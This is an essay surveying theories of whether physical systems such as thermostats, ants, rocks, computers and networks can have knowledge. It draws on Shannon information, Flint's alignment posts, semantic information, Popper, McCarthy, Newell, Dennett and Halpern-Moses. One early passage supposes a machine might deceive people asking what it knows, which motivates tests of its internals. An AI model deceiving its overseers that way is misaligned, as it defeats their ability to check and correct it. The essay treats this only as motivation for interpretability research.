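Dretske also tried to explain belief in terms of information. A camera image of an apple contains information about its colour, its size and the bowl it is in. To classify the object as an apple, a system has to discard most of this information. Dretske held that a system that doesn't, such as a computer that only passes on what it receives, recognises nothing. Through learning, some internal structures acquire the function of carrying one particular piece of information, such as that something is an apple. He took these structures to be beliefs, which are false when they occur without that information. On this account, a thermometer has information but no knowledge, and whether an ant or a robot has knowledge depends on how it processes and learns from what it senses.

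### Measuring information in bits

Dretske's condition is all or nothing. The mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, measures instead how much the state of one thing tells about the state of another. This quantity is called mutual information. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. Each term compares how often two states occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

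Suppose a crude thermometer can only show "hot" or "cold", the room is hot half of the time, and the display is right nine times out of ten, whichever the room is. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Room hot | Room cold |
|---|---|---|
| Display shows "hot" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Display shows "cold" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the display and the room were unrelated, each combination would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

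2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

By Shannon's measure, the noisy thermometer gives a little over half a bit, compared with 1 bit for a perfect display and 0 for one that worked by tossing a coin. Under Dretske's definition, it never carries the information that the room is hot, because a "hot" display makes this only 0.9 likely.

Mutual information differs from knowledge in other ways. A thermometer that shows "cold" in every hot room and "hot" in every cold one scores a full bit, because anyone who understood the fault could work out from it whether the room was hot or cold. The measure is also symmetrical, so the room carries as much information about the thermometer as the thermometer does about the room. It is also an average over many occasions and, as Dretske pointed out, we can learn from an average how much a source typically conveys,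 but not what it conveyed on a particular occasion.

### Looking for a map inside a physical system

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, tried to define knowledge without mentioning belief. He works on AI safety and wanted to find out what a machine has learned. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might want to switch it off if it had built up a sophisticated model of human psychology. The machine might deceive people who asked what it knew, so Flint wanted a test he could apply directly to its insides.

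Flint's opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, imagines a sealed shipping container holding animals, plants and computers. Someone points to a region inside and says that knowledge is accumulating there. The post asks what would have to be physically true for that claim to be correct. Flint ruled out answers that treat "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. He also wanted the answer to cover anything that can deliberately steer the future, since he suspected that nothing can do this without knowledge of its surroundings.

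He first considered whether knowledge accumulates wherever one part of the world increasingly resembles the rest. As a sailing ship surveys a coast, for example, the lines on its chart come to look more and more like the shore. But the same chart stored as a computer file would hold just as much knowledge, and nobody who looked at the electrical charges in the memory cells would see a coastline.

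Mutual information avoids this difficulty because it captures correlations of any form. An investigator could run the same set-up many times with differently shaped coasts and check whether the state of the memory varies with the shape. Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth makes tiny changes in the rock's surface, so over time the rock acquires an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. The same is true of almost any object exposed to light, so under this definition almost everything would have knowledge.

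In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tried to exclude the rock by counting only information that a system stores in a robust form. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in many ways, but engineers group these arrangements into two states, high and low. Someone who knows which cells are high and which are low can predict the computer's next step without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls a grouping with this property a digital abstraction layer. DNA has one too, because the atoms in a base can be arranged in many slightly different ways, but only the four types of base matter. Each position can therefore store two bits. On the revised definition, knowledge is mutual information between these high-level states and the surroundings. This excludes the faint traces of light in the rock, because no such grouping captures them.

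This definition gives the wrong result for a computer that records everything its camera sees and does nothing else. It has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that uses the images to work out where things are. If the second computer then deletes the images and keeps only its model of where things are, its mutual information with its surroundings goes down, although most people would say it had learned something. Flint also admitted, after a reader's objection, that the definition did not handle self-knowledge. A system's low-level states determine its high-level ones, so the mutual information between them equals the amount of variety in the high-level states, whether or not the system has found out anything about itself.

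The difficulty with the recorder arises because calculation alone cannot increase the mutual information between stored data and the events that produced them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the standard theory gives such results partly because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a simple learning method. By the standard measures it learned next to nothing, yet it came to play better than any human. The paper proposes a new measure, epiplexity, which is roughly the size of the model that allows the shortest description of some data within a fixed limit on computation. Whatever the model cannot predict counts as randomness. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a related measure, predictive V-information,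 which also allows computation to create information that an observer can use.

Epiplexity explains how a machine can gain something by turning recordings into a model, but it is less clear that the gain is knowledge. Epiplexity depends on the observer's computing budget, so the same file can be full of structure for one observer and noise for another. Finzi and colleagues also say that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. A model trained on the moves of an invented game could score highly without containing any truths about the world outside the game.

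### Actions that fit one particular world

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, the fifth post in the series, turns from measuring what a system stores to examining what it does. Flint's example is a computer searching the sky for a satellite, with enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it takes in observations, it commits to an estimate of the satellite's location, and just before transmitting it would fail badly if the satellite were anywhere else. Learning therefore makes its success depend more and more on the world being a certain way.

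Flint derived a test from this definition. It freezes a go-kart as it approaches a right-hand bend, puts it in front of a left-hand bend instead, and compares how it then does with how it would have done if it had been approaching the left-hand bend all along. A go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns will do worse after the switch, because it has already prepared for the wrong bend. One that drives straight until it bumps into a wall will do equally well either way. Adding a recorder that stores every bump makes no difference, so the definition correctly implies that the always-recording camera has no knowledge. The more such switches worsen a system's performance, on average, the more it knew about where it was.

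Ant researchers had long done something very similar in their displacement experiments. By Flint's test, a displaced ant that runs the wrong way has accumulated knowledge of where its nest was, and applying the test doesn't require deciding whether the ant has beliefs.

However, things other than knowledge can make a system do worse after a switch. A go-kart that had spent an hour on a muddy track might handle a dry one badly because mud had clogged its wheels, without having learned anything about mud. Someone applying the test would have to separate changes that carry information from wear and tear. The test also doesn't distinguish true information from false. If a trick mirror led the go-kart to prepare for a bend that was not there, it would still be set up for one particular kind of road, and moving it to a different road could still make it drive worse.

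Flint gave up the definition because of another case. A ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coast, but the ship sinks in a storm before anyone has used the chart. No action ever depended on it, so under the definition no knowledge accumulated on board. Flint thought it would be strange to say this of a crew who were visibly charting the coast accurately. He added in a comment that he would want to know about the vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology even if the machine never acted on it.

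The sinking ship example is a weaker objection than it looks, because the test depends on how a system would behave under changed circumstances. If the storm had missed them, the crew would have steered by the chart. Flint answered a similar suggestion by stipulating that the ship is certain to be destroyed. But a vase that is certain to spend its life in a padded box is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it, and knowledge could be a disposition in the same way. It is harder to say which changes of circumstance the test should allow. A chart would guide sailors if they unrolled it, but the orbiting rock would also guide historians if they had instruments fine enough to read it.

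Flint did not reach a definition, but he concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, and that what turns it into knowledge has to do with being useful and accessible. His counterexamples give good support to the claim that information is not sufficient. They give less support to the claim that it is necessary, which depends on what the information is about. Someone who proves a theorem learns something, but the theorem could not have been false, so her brain has nothing to be correlated with in Shannon's sense. Dretske avoided this problem by restricting his analysis to facts that could have been otherwise.

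### Whether the rock knows

Readers who commented on Flint's posts proposed several solutions. Under the first post, a reader called duck_master accepted that the rock knows about human affairs, because a being that examined it closely enough could recover that information. On this view, what an object knows depends on the level of detail at which it is described. The rock as a collection of particles knows a great deal, while the rock as a visible lump knows roughly what it is made of and how it broke. When another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, duck_master answered that an object lacks knowledge of a fact when nothing connects the object with that fact.

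This position is consistent and simple, but it leaves Flint and most other people unable to use the word "knowledge" to make the distinctions they need. A vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology, a vacuum cleaner with a full memory card and a brick on the same carpet would all know about their owner, and we would still have to explain what makes them different, using some other word. Duck_master in effect granted this by going on to define "actionable knowledge" as a representation simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. A computer that stored only scrambled codes of what it saw, which nobody could feasibly unscramble, would have ordinary knowledge but no actionable knowledge.

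That suggests measuring how simply the information can be decoded. A reader called Chris Leong proposed looking for the simplest interpretation on which a physical system represents certain facts. Another, Chloe Thompson, gave this a formula based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. If x is a description of the fact and r is the state of the region, the knowledge in r about x is

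K(x) − K(x | r),

which is how much shorter the program becomes when it has r to work from. A chart would score highly, because a short program can get from the chart to the coastline.

Thompson soon withdrew the proposal. The formula counts a program's length but not its running time. If someone encrypted the chart with a short password, a short program that tries every possible password might recover the coastline in a billion years, and the formula would rate the encrypted file almost as highly as the unencrypted one. Thompson also found that, averaged over many cases, the measure comes close to Shannon's mutual information, which had already failed. Measures with a computing budget, such as epiplexity, account for running time, but someone has to specify whose budget to use.

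The formula also ignores how the match came about, which she at first counted as an advantage. If a man puts a dot on a map at random and it happens to fall where a ship is, the map scores as well as if he had seen the ship. Gettier cases depend on this kind of luck. She noted that one could require a reliable correlation instead, but this leads back to mutual information and the rock.

Flint doubted that simplicity was what mattered. A textbook of Newtonian mechanics is much longer and more complicated, especially as a computer file, than a piece of wood notched every night to record the Moon's position, yet it gives its reader far more power to predict and act. Part of the difference is presumably that Newton's laws apply to cannonballs and tides as well as the Moon. One could try to measure this breadth of application, but only after choosing the range of questions that the reader might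 want to answer.

This is why other readers thought that knowledge must be relative to an interpreter or a goal. Leong doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a neat definition. Charlie Steiner suggested that talk of knowledge is part of how observers model things as agents, a view with a long history in the philosophy of mind. A comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* applied the idea to the sinking ship. People think the chart contains knowledge because they expect somebody to be able to read a chart, and nobody could predict this from the positions of its atoms without also considering who might read it.

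Another comment on the same post turned this into a definition. A parchment contains knowledge about a coast, for a given navigator, to the extent that she can adjust her steering to the coast by looking only at the parchment. Ten thousand hours of film taken from ships would also contain this knowledge, but to a lesser degree, because she would need so long to work out the shape of the coast. The commenter tried to restate the definition without the word "navigator" by saying that anything that uses the parchment will reach its destination from a wider range of starting conditions than it would otherwise. A navigator who is on the other side of the world and has no reason to visit that coast is a problem for this version. The parchment cannot help her reach any of her destinations, so it would count as knowledge for her only if her goals changed.

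I think the relative definition survives this, because the parchment would help a sailor who wanted to go there, just as a key fits a lock that nobody wants to open. Flint accepted that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but he still worried about an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode. He thought it surely differs objectively from an ordinary rock that arrives from space.

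### Information that keeps a system in existence

If knowledge depends on a goal, a physical definition of it needs a goal that does not come from an outside observer. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose the system's own continued existence as that goal. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to keep existing. They avoid the word "knowledge", but their definition applies to any physical system and is the most exact attempt so far to separate the information that matters to a system from the rest.

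The idea is to scramble the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system becomes less likely to survive. If birds that remember where they hid food in a forest are each moved to a random forest, with their memories unchanged, many more of them will starve over the following year. Their information about the hiding places therefore has value for them. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster than before. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy to keep going, but it does about as well when moved to another patch of warm ocean, so it too has very little semantic information.

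To make this precise, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a measure of how well a system is surviving, which they call its viability. They use negative entropy:

V(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over very many states. Of all the ways in which a bacterium's atoms could be arranged, only a minute fraction make a living bacterium, so if its entropy is high it is almost certainly dead.

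Let X₀ be the system and Y₀ its environment at the start. The real starting distribution p(x₀,y₀) includes the correlations between them. The scrambled one, p(x₀)p(y₀), keeps the system and the environment as they are separately but removes every correlation. Both then develop under the same physical laws until a later time τ. The value of the information is the difference in viability at the end:

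ΔV = V(actual, at τ) − V(scrambled, at τ).

The amount of semantic information is a separate quantity, found by scrambling as much of the mutual information as possible without changing viability and measuring what is left. Suppose a system carries one bit of information about which of two places has food, and a thousand bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. It has 1,001 bits of mutual information, of which only one is semantic.

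In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, an agent sits in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. It starts out knowing which one, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of mutual information. But it can eat food that is within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the second, third and fourth places. Treating these three as one gives probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and so 1.37 bits of semantic information. Scrambling all the mutual information lowers the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits, because without it the agent often starves.

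The proposal helps with some of Flint's cases. It applies however a system stores its information, so it can handle a coastline recorded in computer memory as easily as one drawn on paper. The orbiting rock has almost no semantic information, since scrambling the traces of light on its surface would not make it fall apart any sooner. A robot that uses its images to avoid falling down the stairs has some, but a machine that records everything and uses nothing has none. However, the proposal still doesn't capture the knowledge gained through computation. If the robot is going to turn its images into a model before time τ, scrambling the raw images would harm it, so they count in full before it has computed anything from them.

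The chart on the doomed ship has no value on this measure either, if every ship in the calculation is going to sink. Charts do have value if the calculation covers a whole fleet and some of the ships use their charts to escape the storm and find harbour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that results depend on the starting distribution, the timescale and the line between system and environment, and that the scientist chooses all three. They suggest searching instead for the choices that make semantic information largest, which might automatically pick out the agents in a physical system. This is a promising way to get the definition Flint wanted, one that does not take agents for granted. The scientist would still choose the measure of viability. In their defence, Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that such a measure has to apply to everything from a rock to a galaxy, and that nearly any goal requires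 its owner to go on existing.

Semantic information differs most from knowledge when the accuracy of information does not match its effect on survival. Most people who know that Turin is in Italy would live just as long without knowing it. Under the proposal, information also counts as mistaken when it shortens the life of the system that has it, as with a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away. But a honeybee that correctly detects a bear at the hive and stings it will usually die. Treating the colony as the system can give a better answer, although the individual bee detected the bear.

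Other researchers have begun to apply the theory to simulations. In *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), a simulated forager finds food with the help of a sensor, and the experimenters interfere with what the sensor passes on. The interference does no harm until it reaches a threshold, after which every further bit of information the forager loses reduces its chance of survival. *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests that researchers could study the same thing in the laboratory with synthetic cells, which can be designed to respond to chosen chemical signals. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) calls the full calculation computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems, so nobody can yet use it to find out what a vacuum cleaner or a plover knows.

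### Knowledge without a knower

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that knowledge could exist without a knower. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) distinguished three "worlds": physical things, mental states, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. A person who says "I know" is talking about her state of mind, but scientific knowledge belongs to the third world. Popper held that it does not depend on anyone believing it or even being aware of it.

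His best example is a set of logarithm tables that a computer has calculated and printed. The books may sit unopened in libraries for years, and some of the figures may never be looked at while humans exist, yet each figure states a mathematical truth. The tables count as a book because someone could understand them. If visitors from space found and deciphered them after humans had died out, they would learn what the tables had contained all along. A later lecture, *Three Worlds*, adds that physically very different editions of the Bible are copies of the same book if they have the same text. One would want to say the same about a chart on paper and that chart in a computer.

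To show how much this third world matters, Popper imagined that all machines were destroyed, together with everyone's memory of how to make and use them. If the libraries survived, civilisation could recover after much suffering. If the libraries burned too, recovery would take many thousands of years. This is good evidence that books make a difference which the contents of people's heads cannot explain. But recovery with the libraries intact also depends on people who can still learn from books, so it does not show that a book holds knowledge independently of possible readers. Popper himself held that a book contains knowledge only if somebody could in principle decipher it.

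*The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) objects that Popper never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the critical thinking that makes it grow. Popper thought science advances by testing and rejecting theories, and a theory cannot test itself. The objection is serious for an account of how knowledge grows, but less so for the modest claim that an unread table contains truths. More important here, Popper's objective knowledge need not be true, since he included false theories and unsolved problems in it. He was therefore describing something other than the factive state that epistemologists study. He said as much, and added that it did not interest him whether he was entitled to the word "knowledge".

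The physicist David Deutsch extended this view from books to genes. In the interview *Finding Our Way*, he describes knowledge as true and useful information about the world that, once it exists in physical form, tends to persist. It remains the same knowledge when it passes from speech to paper to a computer. In a conversation with him, the investor Naval Ravikant recalls Deutsch's example of well-adapted genes, which contain knowledge and are copied because of it. A gene that helped build an ant's step counter, for instance, would spread because ants that carried it found their way home, while most random changes to it would leave them lost.

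Molnar (2021), in a thesis that develops Deutsch's ideas, calls this the replicator theory of knowledge and states it more exactly: knowledge is information that, once embodied in a suitable physical system, tends to remain there and helps to cause its own copying, while most variants of it do not. The last clause excludes the orbiting rock. The traces of light on its surface may last for a million years, but any other pattern would have lasted just as long. The clause also separates the two computers in Flint's third case. The recorder keeps a blurred image as faithfully as a sharp one, whereas people keep and copy a model that makes good predictions and discard one that does not.

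Molnar's version drops the requirement of truth, so it seems to count a chain letter as knowledge. A letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain is very effective at getting people to copy it, and most changes to its wording would make it less effective. Some stretches of DNA likewise spread through a genome without benefiting the organism. Deutsch's phrase "true and useful" would exclude the chain letter's threat, but then survival alone no longer defines knowledge, and the definition needs an account of what makes the information in a gene true. Mutual information is not enough for this, for the reasons Flint gave, and genes have no readers who could be said to understand them.

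On Popper's account, an unread chart contained objective knowledge from the moment it was drawn until the sea dissolved the ink, because sailors could have read it. He can say this without holding that the chart itself knows where the coast is. Deutsch's account gives a less direct answer. At the bottom of the sea, an accurate chart lasts no longer than a wrong one. In a busy port it would last much longer, since pilots would copy it and throw away a chart that put the reefs in the wrong place. Whether the chart has the tendency to persist that Deutsch requires thus depends on whether a "suitable" setting includes people who use charts, so the definition again involves interpreters.

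Flint's alien artefact is a harder case. Its inscription can be deciphered, so it passes Popper's test, but a sufficiently advanced scientist could also recover the history of an ordinary meteorite from its crystals. The difference seems to be that the inscription makes statements, which can be false. A careless scientist could misread the crystals, but the crystals themselves don't state anything. The inscription can be wrong because its makers used signs according to rules. The artefact's atoms alone could not determine those rules, which are facts about the makers and their intended readers.

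Suppose, finally, that dust had scratched the same marks into a meteorite by chance. Popper did not require an author, so the marks would still pass his test if they can be deciphered. Deutsch could say that people would copy them once they turned out to be useful. But an astronomer who deciphered the marks and believed them without checking would be right only by luck, like Russell's man with the stopped clock. She would not know any physics from them until she had tested what they said against experiments.

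## Knowledge as a description of behaviour: thermostats, computers and networks

Some of Flint's readers suspected that talk of knowledge is part of how observers make sense of a system. Several computer scientists and philosophers had already developed this idea in detail. They hold that a system knows something when saying so is a correct or useful way to explain what it does. On this view, we can say that an ant or a computer knows the way home without finding a special ingredient inside it. But there has to be some way to tell a good description from a fanciful one.

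### When to say that a thermostat believes something

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes or knows something when the sentence gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought such a description is useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

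His simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It also doesn't need the concept of being too cold, because those words belong to the observer's language.

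McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He still saw a modest benefit in the same three beliefs describing all thermostats, however they measure temperature. When his house was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

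Describing a machine in terms of beliefs is more useful when its program is complicated. Even someone who has the complete code may be unable to observe the program's current state, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. Suppose a shared computer does not run a user's job. A technician might hypothesise that it believes the user has used up his quota, or that it believes the job needs an unavailable resource. The technician can often test such hypotheses with little understanding of how the program works.

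McCarthy proposed criteria for judging ascribed beliefs as a set, to exclude fanciful descriptions. The set should include the obvious consequences of its members and be as consistent as possible. New beliefs should come from observation, communication or reasoning. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. An observer should ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour and internal changes require, and so none to a stone that just lies there.

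Many people will still think it wrong to credit a thermostat with beliefs. Bennett's explanation in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is that mental terms are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A plover's various ways of leading an intruder away meet this condition. A single thermostat's behaviour does not, because one simple mechanism explains all of it. McCarthy's point about thermostats in general partly answers this objection, because their shared "beliefs" unify many different mechanisms. But the term "temperature controller" unifies them just as well without mentioning beliefs.

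McCarthy gave criteria for belief but no separate test for knowledge, though one could be useful to a repairer. If a jammed thermostat happens to give the right reading, she needs to know that it would have given the same reading in a freezing room. Someone could tell her this briefly by saying that the thermostat is right but doesn't know the temperature.

### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Allen Newell, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, made the bolder claim that computers have a level of organisation above the program, at which the system is simply an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. At lower levels, an engineer can describe a computer as electrical circuits, as logic gates that process ones and zeros, or as a program that works on symbols, and a programmer can usually ignore the voltages.

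Behaviour at this level follows one law, which Newell called the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that an action would achieve one of its goals, it chooses that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer must attribute to the agent to work out its behaviour from this principle. For example, programmers may say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. They mean that its present procedures, using its present data, could not lead it to the move that avoids the draw.

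Newell distinguished knowledge from anything stored in memory. A good chess player can work out indefinitely many facts about one position, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it can do so next move, and whether it could if the bishop moved. No finite memory could list them all, so a chess program instead has some data and procedures that extract answers from the data when it needs them. A printed map has no such procedures, so on Newell's account the map alone knows nothing. McCarthy applied the term more broadly, and suggested that a program for planning trips might ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books.

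Newell conceded that the knowledge level is radically incomplete, because an agent's knowledge and goals often leave open what it will do. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady or the Tiger?*, a man must open one of two doors. The princess who loves him knows which door hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival he would have to marry, and she signals to him which to open. Even an observer who knew everything she knew and wanted could not tell which door she chose. Newell nevertheless thought that the knowledge level is as real as the other levels. An arbitrary electronic circuit does not run a program, however one looks at it, and he thought it similarly unclear in what sense a system could have knowledge if nobody could treat it as rational.

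Newell's definition of knowledge does not mention truth. If a delivery robot with an old map drives to a shop that has closed, an observer can explain the trip by saying the robot "knows" the shop is there. Epistemologists would call this a false belief. Newell's theory is therefore mainly about belief in their sense, and it is better at explaining why an agent acts than why it succeeds.

### Dennett's real patterns

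Philosophers know the same general approach mainly through Daniel Dennett, who introduced his version in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone who adopts what he calls the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if this gives useful predictions. Alternatively, one can predict behaviour by applying the laws of physics (the physical stance) or by assuming that the system will work as designed (the design stance).

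In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) responded to the worry that this makes beliefs only a convenient fiction by arguing that they are as real as other patterns in the world. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program had produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, with varying amounts of random error. Someone sending a fairly clean picture can describe the stripes and list the exceptions instead of listing all 900 dots. With enough error, the list of exceptions grows so long that the description saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

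Dennett applied this to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with three turns or stays on, and any other cell turns or stays off. In principle, a few trillion cells could form a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule, but would have to do so for trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who saw the cells as a chess player could predict the next move in her head by looking for the best one. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage the computer. Dennett thinks the effort saved is easily worth those errors.

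Usefulness in this sense depends on predicting well, not just on being popular. Astrologers claim to see patterns in people's lives but, as Dennett points out, nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns. Predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires works far better than chance.

Dennett's argument is about belief, but one can extend it to knowledge, which Kornblith used to explain the plovers' success. An observer who says that a harbour pilot knows the safe channel can predict which way she will steer, and also that the ship will get through. To detect this pattern, the observer has to check where the reefs are as well as what the pilot does.

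### What a computer in a network knows

Engineers who design computer networks also talk about knowledge. They say, for instance, that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows its message arrived and can delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave such remarks an exact meaning. They built on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 analysed knowledge in terms of the possibilities a person can rule out.

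In their model, each computer, or processor, has a local state. This is the information available to it at a given moment, such as the contents of its memory or a full record of the messages it has sent and received. A possible situation is a moment in one of the histories that the whole network could have. The definition is then:

Processor i knows p in situation s if and only if p is true in every possible situation where i has the same local state as in s.

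In this sense, a processor can know only what is true, because the actual situation is one of those in which the processor has its actual state. Beliefs and reasons are not part of the definition.

Suppose machine A has to send machine B a single digit, 0 or 1, over a link that sometimes loses messages. If B receives the digit, it sends back one reply, which may also get lost. When the digit is 1, there are three possible outcomes:

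| Outcome | A's local state | B's local state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message lost | Digit is 1, no reply | Nothing received |
| 2. Message delivered, reply lost | Digit is 1, no reply | Received 1 |
| 3. Message and reply delivered | Digit is 1, reply received | Received 1 |

There are three matching outcomes when the digit is 0. In outcome 1, B does not know the digit, since B would be in the same state if A had sent a 0 and the message had got lost. In outcome 2, B knows that the digit is 1, because B receives a 1 only in outcomes where A sent one. But A does not know that B knows, since A's state is the same as in outcome 1. In outcome 3, A does know that B knows the digit. But B cannot tell this outcome from outcome 2, so B does not know that A knows this. A could tell B in a third message, but A would not know whether it had arrived.

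The definition does not require a machine to store any sentences. *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein 1985) contrasts this approach with the usual one, on which a machine knows a fact if its memory contains sentences that state or imply it. According to Rosenschein and Kaelbling, a designer can specify an agent in a logic of knowledge and compile the specification into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions. For example, if a robot has a wire that is live only when there is a wall ahead, the robot knows that there is a wall ahead whenever the wire is live.

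A desert ant could know the direction of its nest in the same way, but this depends on which situations count as possible. If they include only ants walking back by themselves, the ant's internal state may fit only one direction. If they also include researchers carrying ants elsewhere, the same state fits many directions, and even an ant that nobody has moved does not know the way home. Dretske faced the same problem when he had to decide which failures of a voltmeter to ignore. The designer of a network can specify what the machines and links might do, but nobody has specified what might happen to an ant in the desert.

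### Two generals who can never agree

A fact is common knowledge between two parties when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. People can create it by shaking hands on a deal or announcing something in front of everyone.

In the coordinated attack problem, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have not agreed on a plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the messenger gets through. A does not know this, so General B sends a confirmation. B will not attack until he knows that the confirmation has arrived, so A must confirm that too, and so on.

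Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no number of messages is enough to coordinate an attack. With no messages delivered, B has not heard of the plan, so there can be no joint attack. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if the message does not arrive. But then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

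This is because a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and messages that may get lost cannot create it. As the table shows, B cannot tell outcome 3 from outcome 2, A cannot tell outcome 2 from outcome 1, and B cannot tell outcome 1 from one in which a message carrying 0 got lost. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation that can be reached through a chain of such indistinguishable situations. This chain reaches a situation in which the digit is 0, and further replies only lengthen it, so it never becomes common knowledge that the digit is 1.

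Some facts can be common knowledge without messages. If both machines can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five. Real networks also work with less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe weaker states that are enough when machines need only act eventually, or within some fixed time of each other.

This is the best evidence for describing machines as knowing things. An engineer could find the flaw in one method of exchanging messages by examining it, but the concept of common knowledge explains why every method fails. Halpern and Moses also proved the result for any account of knowledge on which processors know only truths and what a processor knows depends only on its own history.

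### Machines that know every theorem

Under the formal definition, a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows, which nobody accepts as true of people. If it knows p, and q follows from p, then q is true in every situation it cannot rule out, so it also knows q. Mathematical theorems are true in every possible situation, so every processor knows all of them. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. A machine that stores the product of two enormous primes "knows" both primes, even if it would need millions of years to find them.

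Halpern and Moses point out that, under this definition, a processor whose state never changed would still know every fact that is true in all possible situations. The definition isn't restricted to computers, so by the same reasoning a brick knows arithmetic. It also applies to Flint's orbiting rock. If the marks left on the rock's surface by light could have arisen only from certain events on Earth, the rock knows that those events took place.

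The definition also implies that any system that doesn't know p knows that it doesn't, because whether it knows p depends only on its local state. An ant that researchers might have moved doesn't know the way home, so by this definition it knows that it doesn't. Yet ants that researchers have moved run confidently in the wrong direction. People also fail this condition whenever they are sure of something false.

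Halpern and Moses thought that different meanings of "know" suit different tasks, and did not present theirs as the only correct one. Under their definition, a processor knows everything that a perfect reasoner could work out from the processor's information. Engineers need this definition to prove that a task is impossible, because if a perfect reasoner could not do the task with that information, no real machine can. Newell's account also credits an agent with everything that follows from what it knows, which he defended as an approximation. It correctly predicts that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures. It is poor at predicting what she will find out in ten minutes from an unfamiliar set of axioms, and Newell would turn to the program level for that.

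Other researchers changed the definition. In the 1980s, Ronald Fagin and Halpern distinguished implicit knowledge, which follows from a processor's information, from explicit knowledge, which also requires the processor to be aware of the proposition. This avoids omniscience but requires specifying what each processor is aware of. Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in the 1990s, gives each processor a procedure for computing answers from its local state. The processor knows p if the procedure returns "yes" for p. If computing time is limited, the machine that stores the product no longer knows the two primes, because its procedure would run out of time before finding them.

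Algorithmic knowledge brings the formal approach closer to reliabilism. A procedure that answered "yes" to everything would be right about every truth, so a source of knowledge must also avoid saying "yes" to falsehoods. The new definition excludes the brick and the rock, which have no procedure for answering questions. A thermostat might still qualify on the single question of whether the room is too cold.

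### Rival descriptions of the same system

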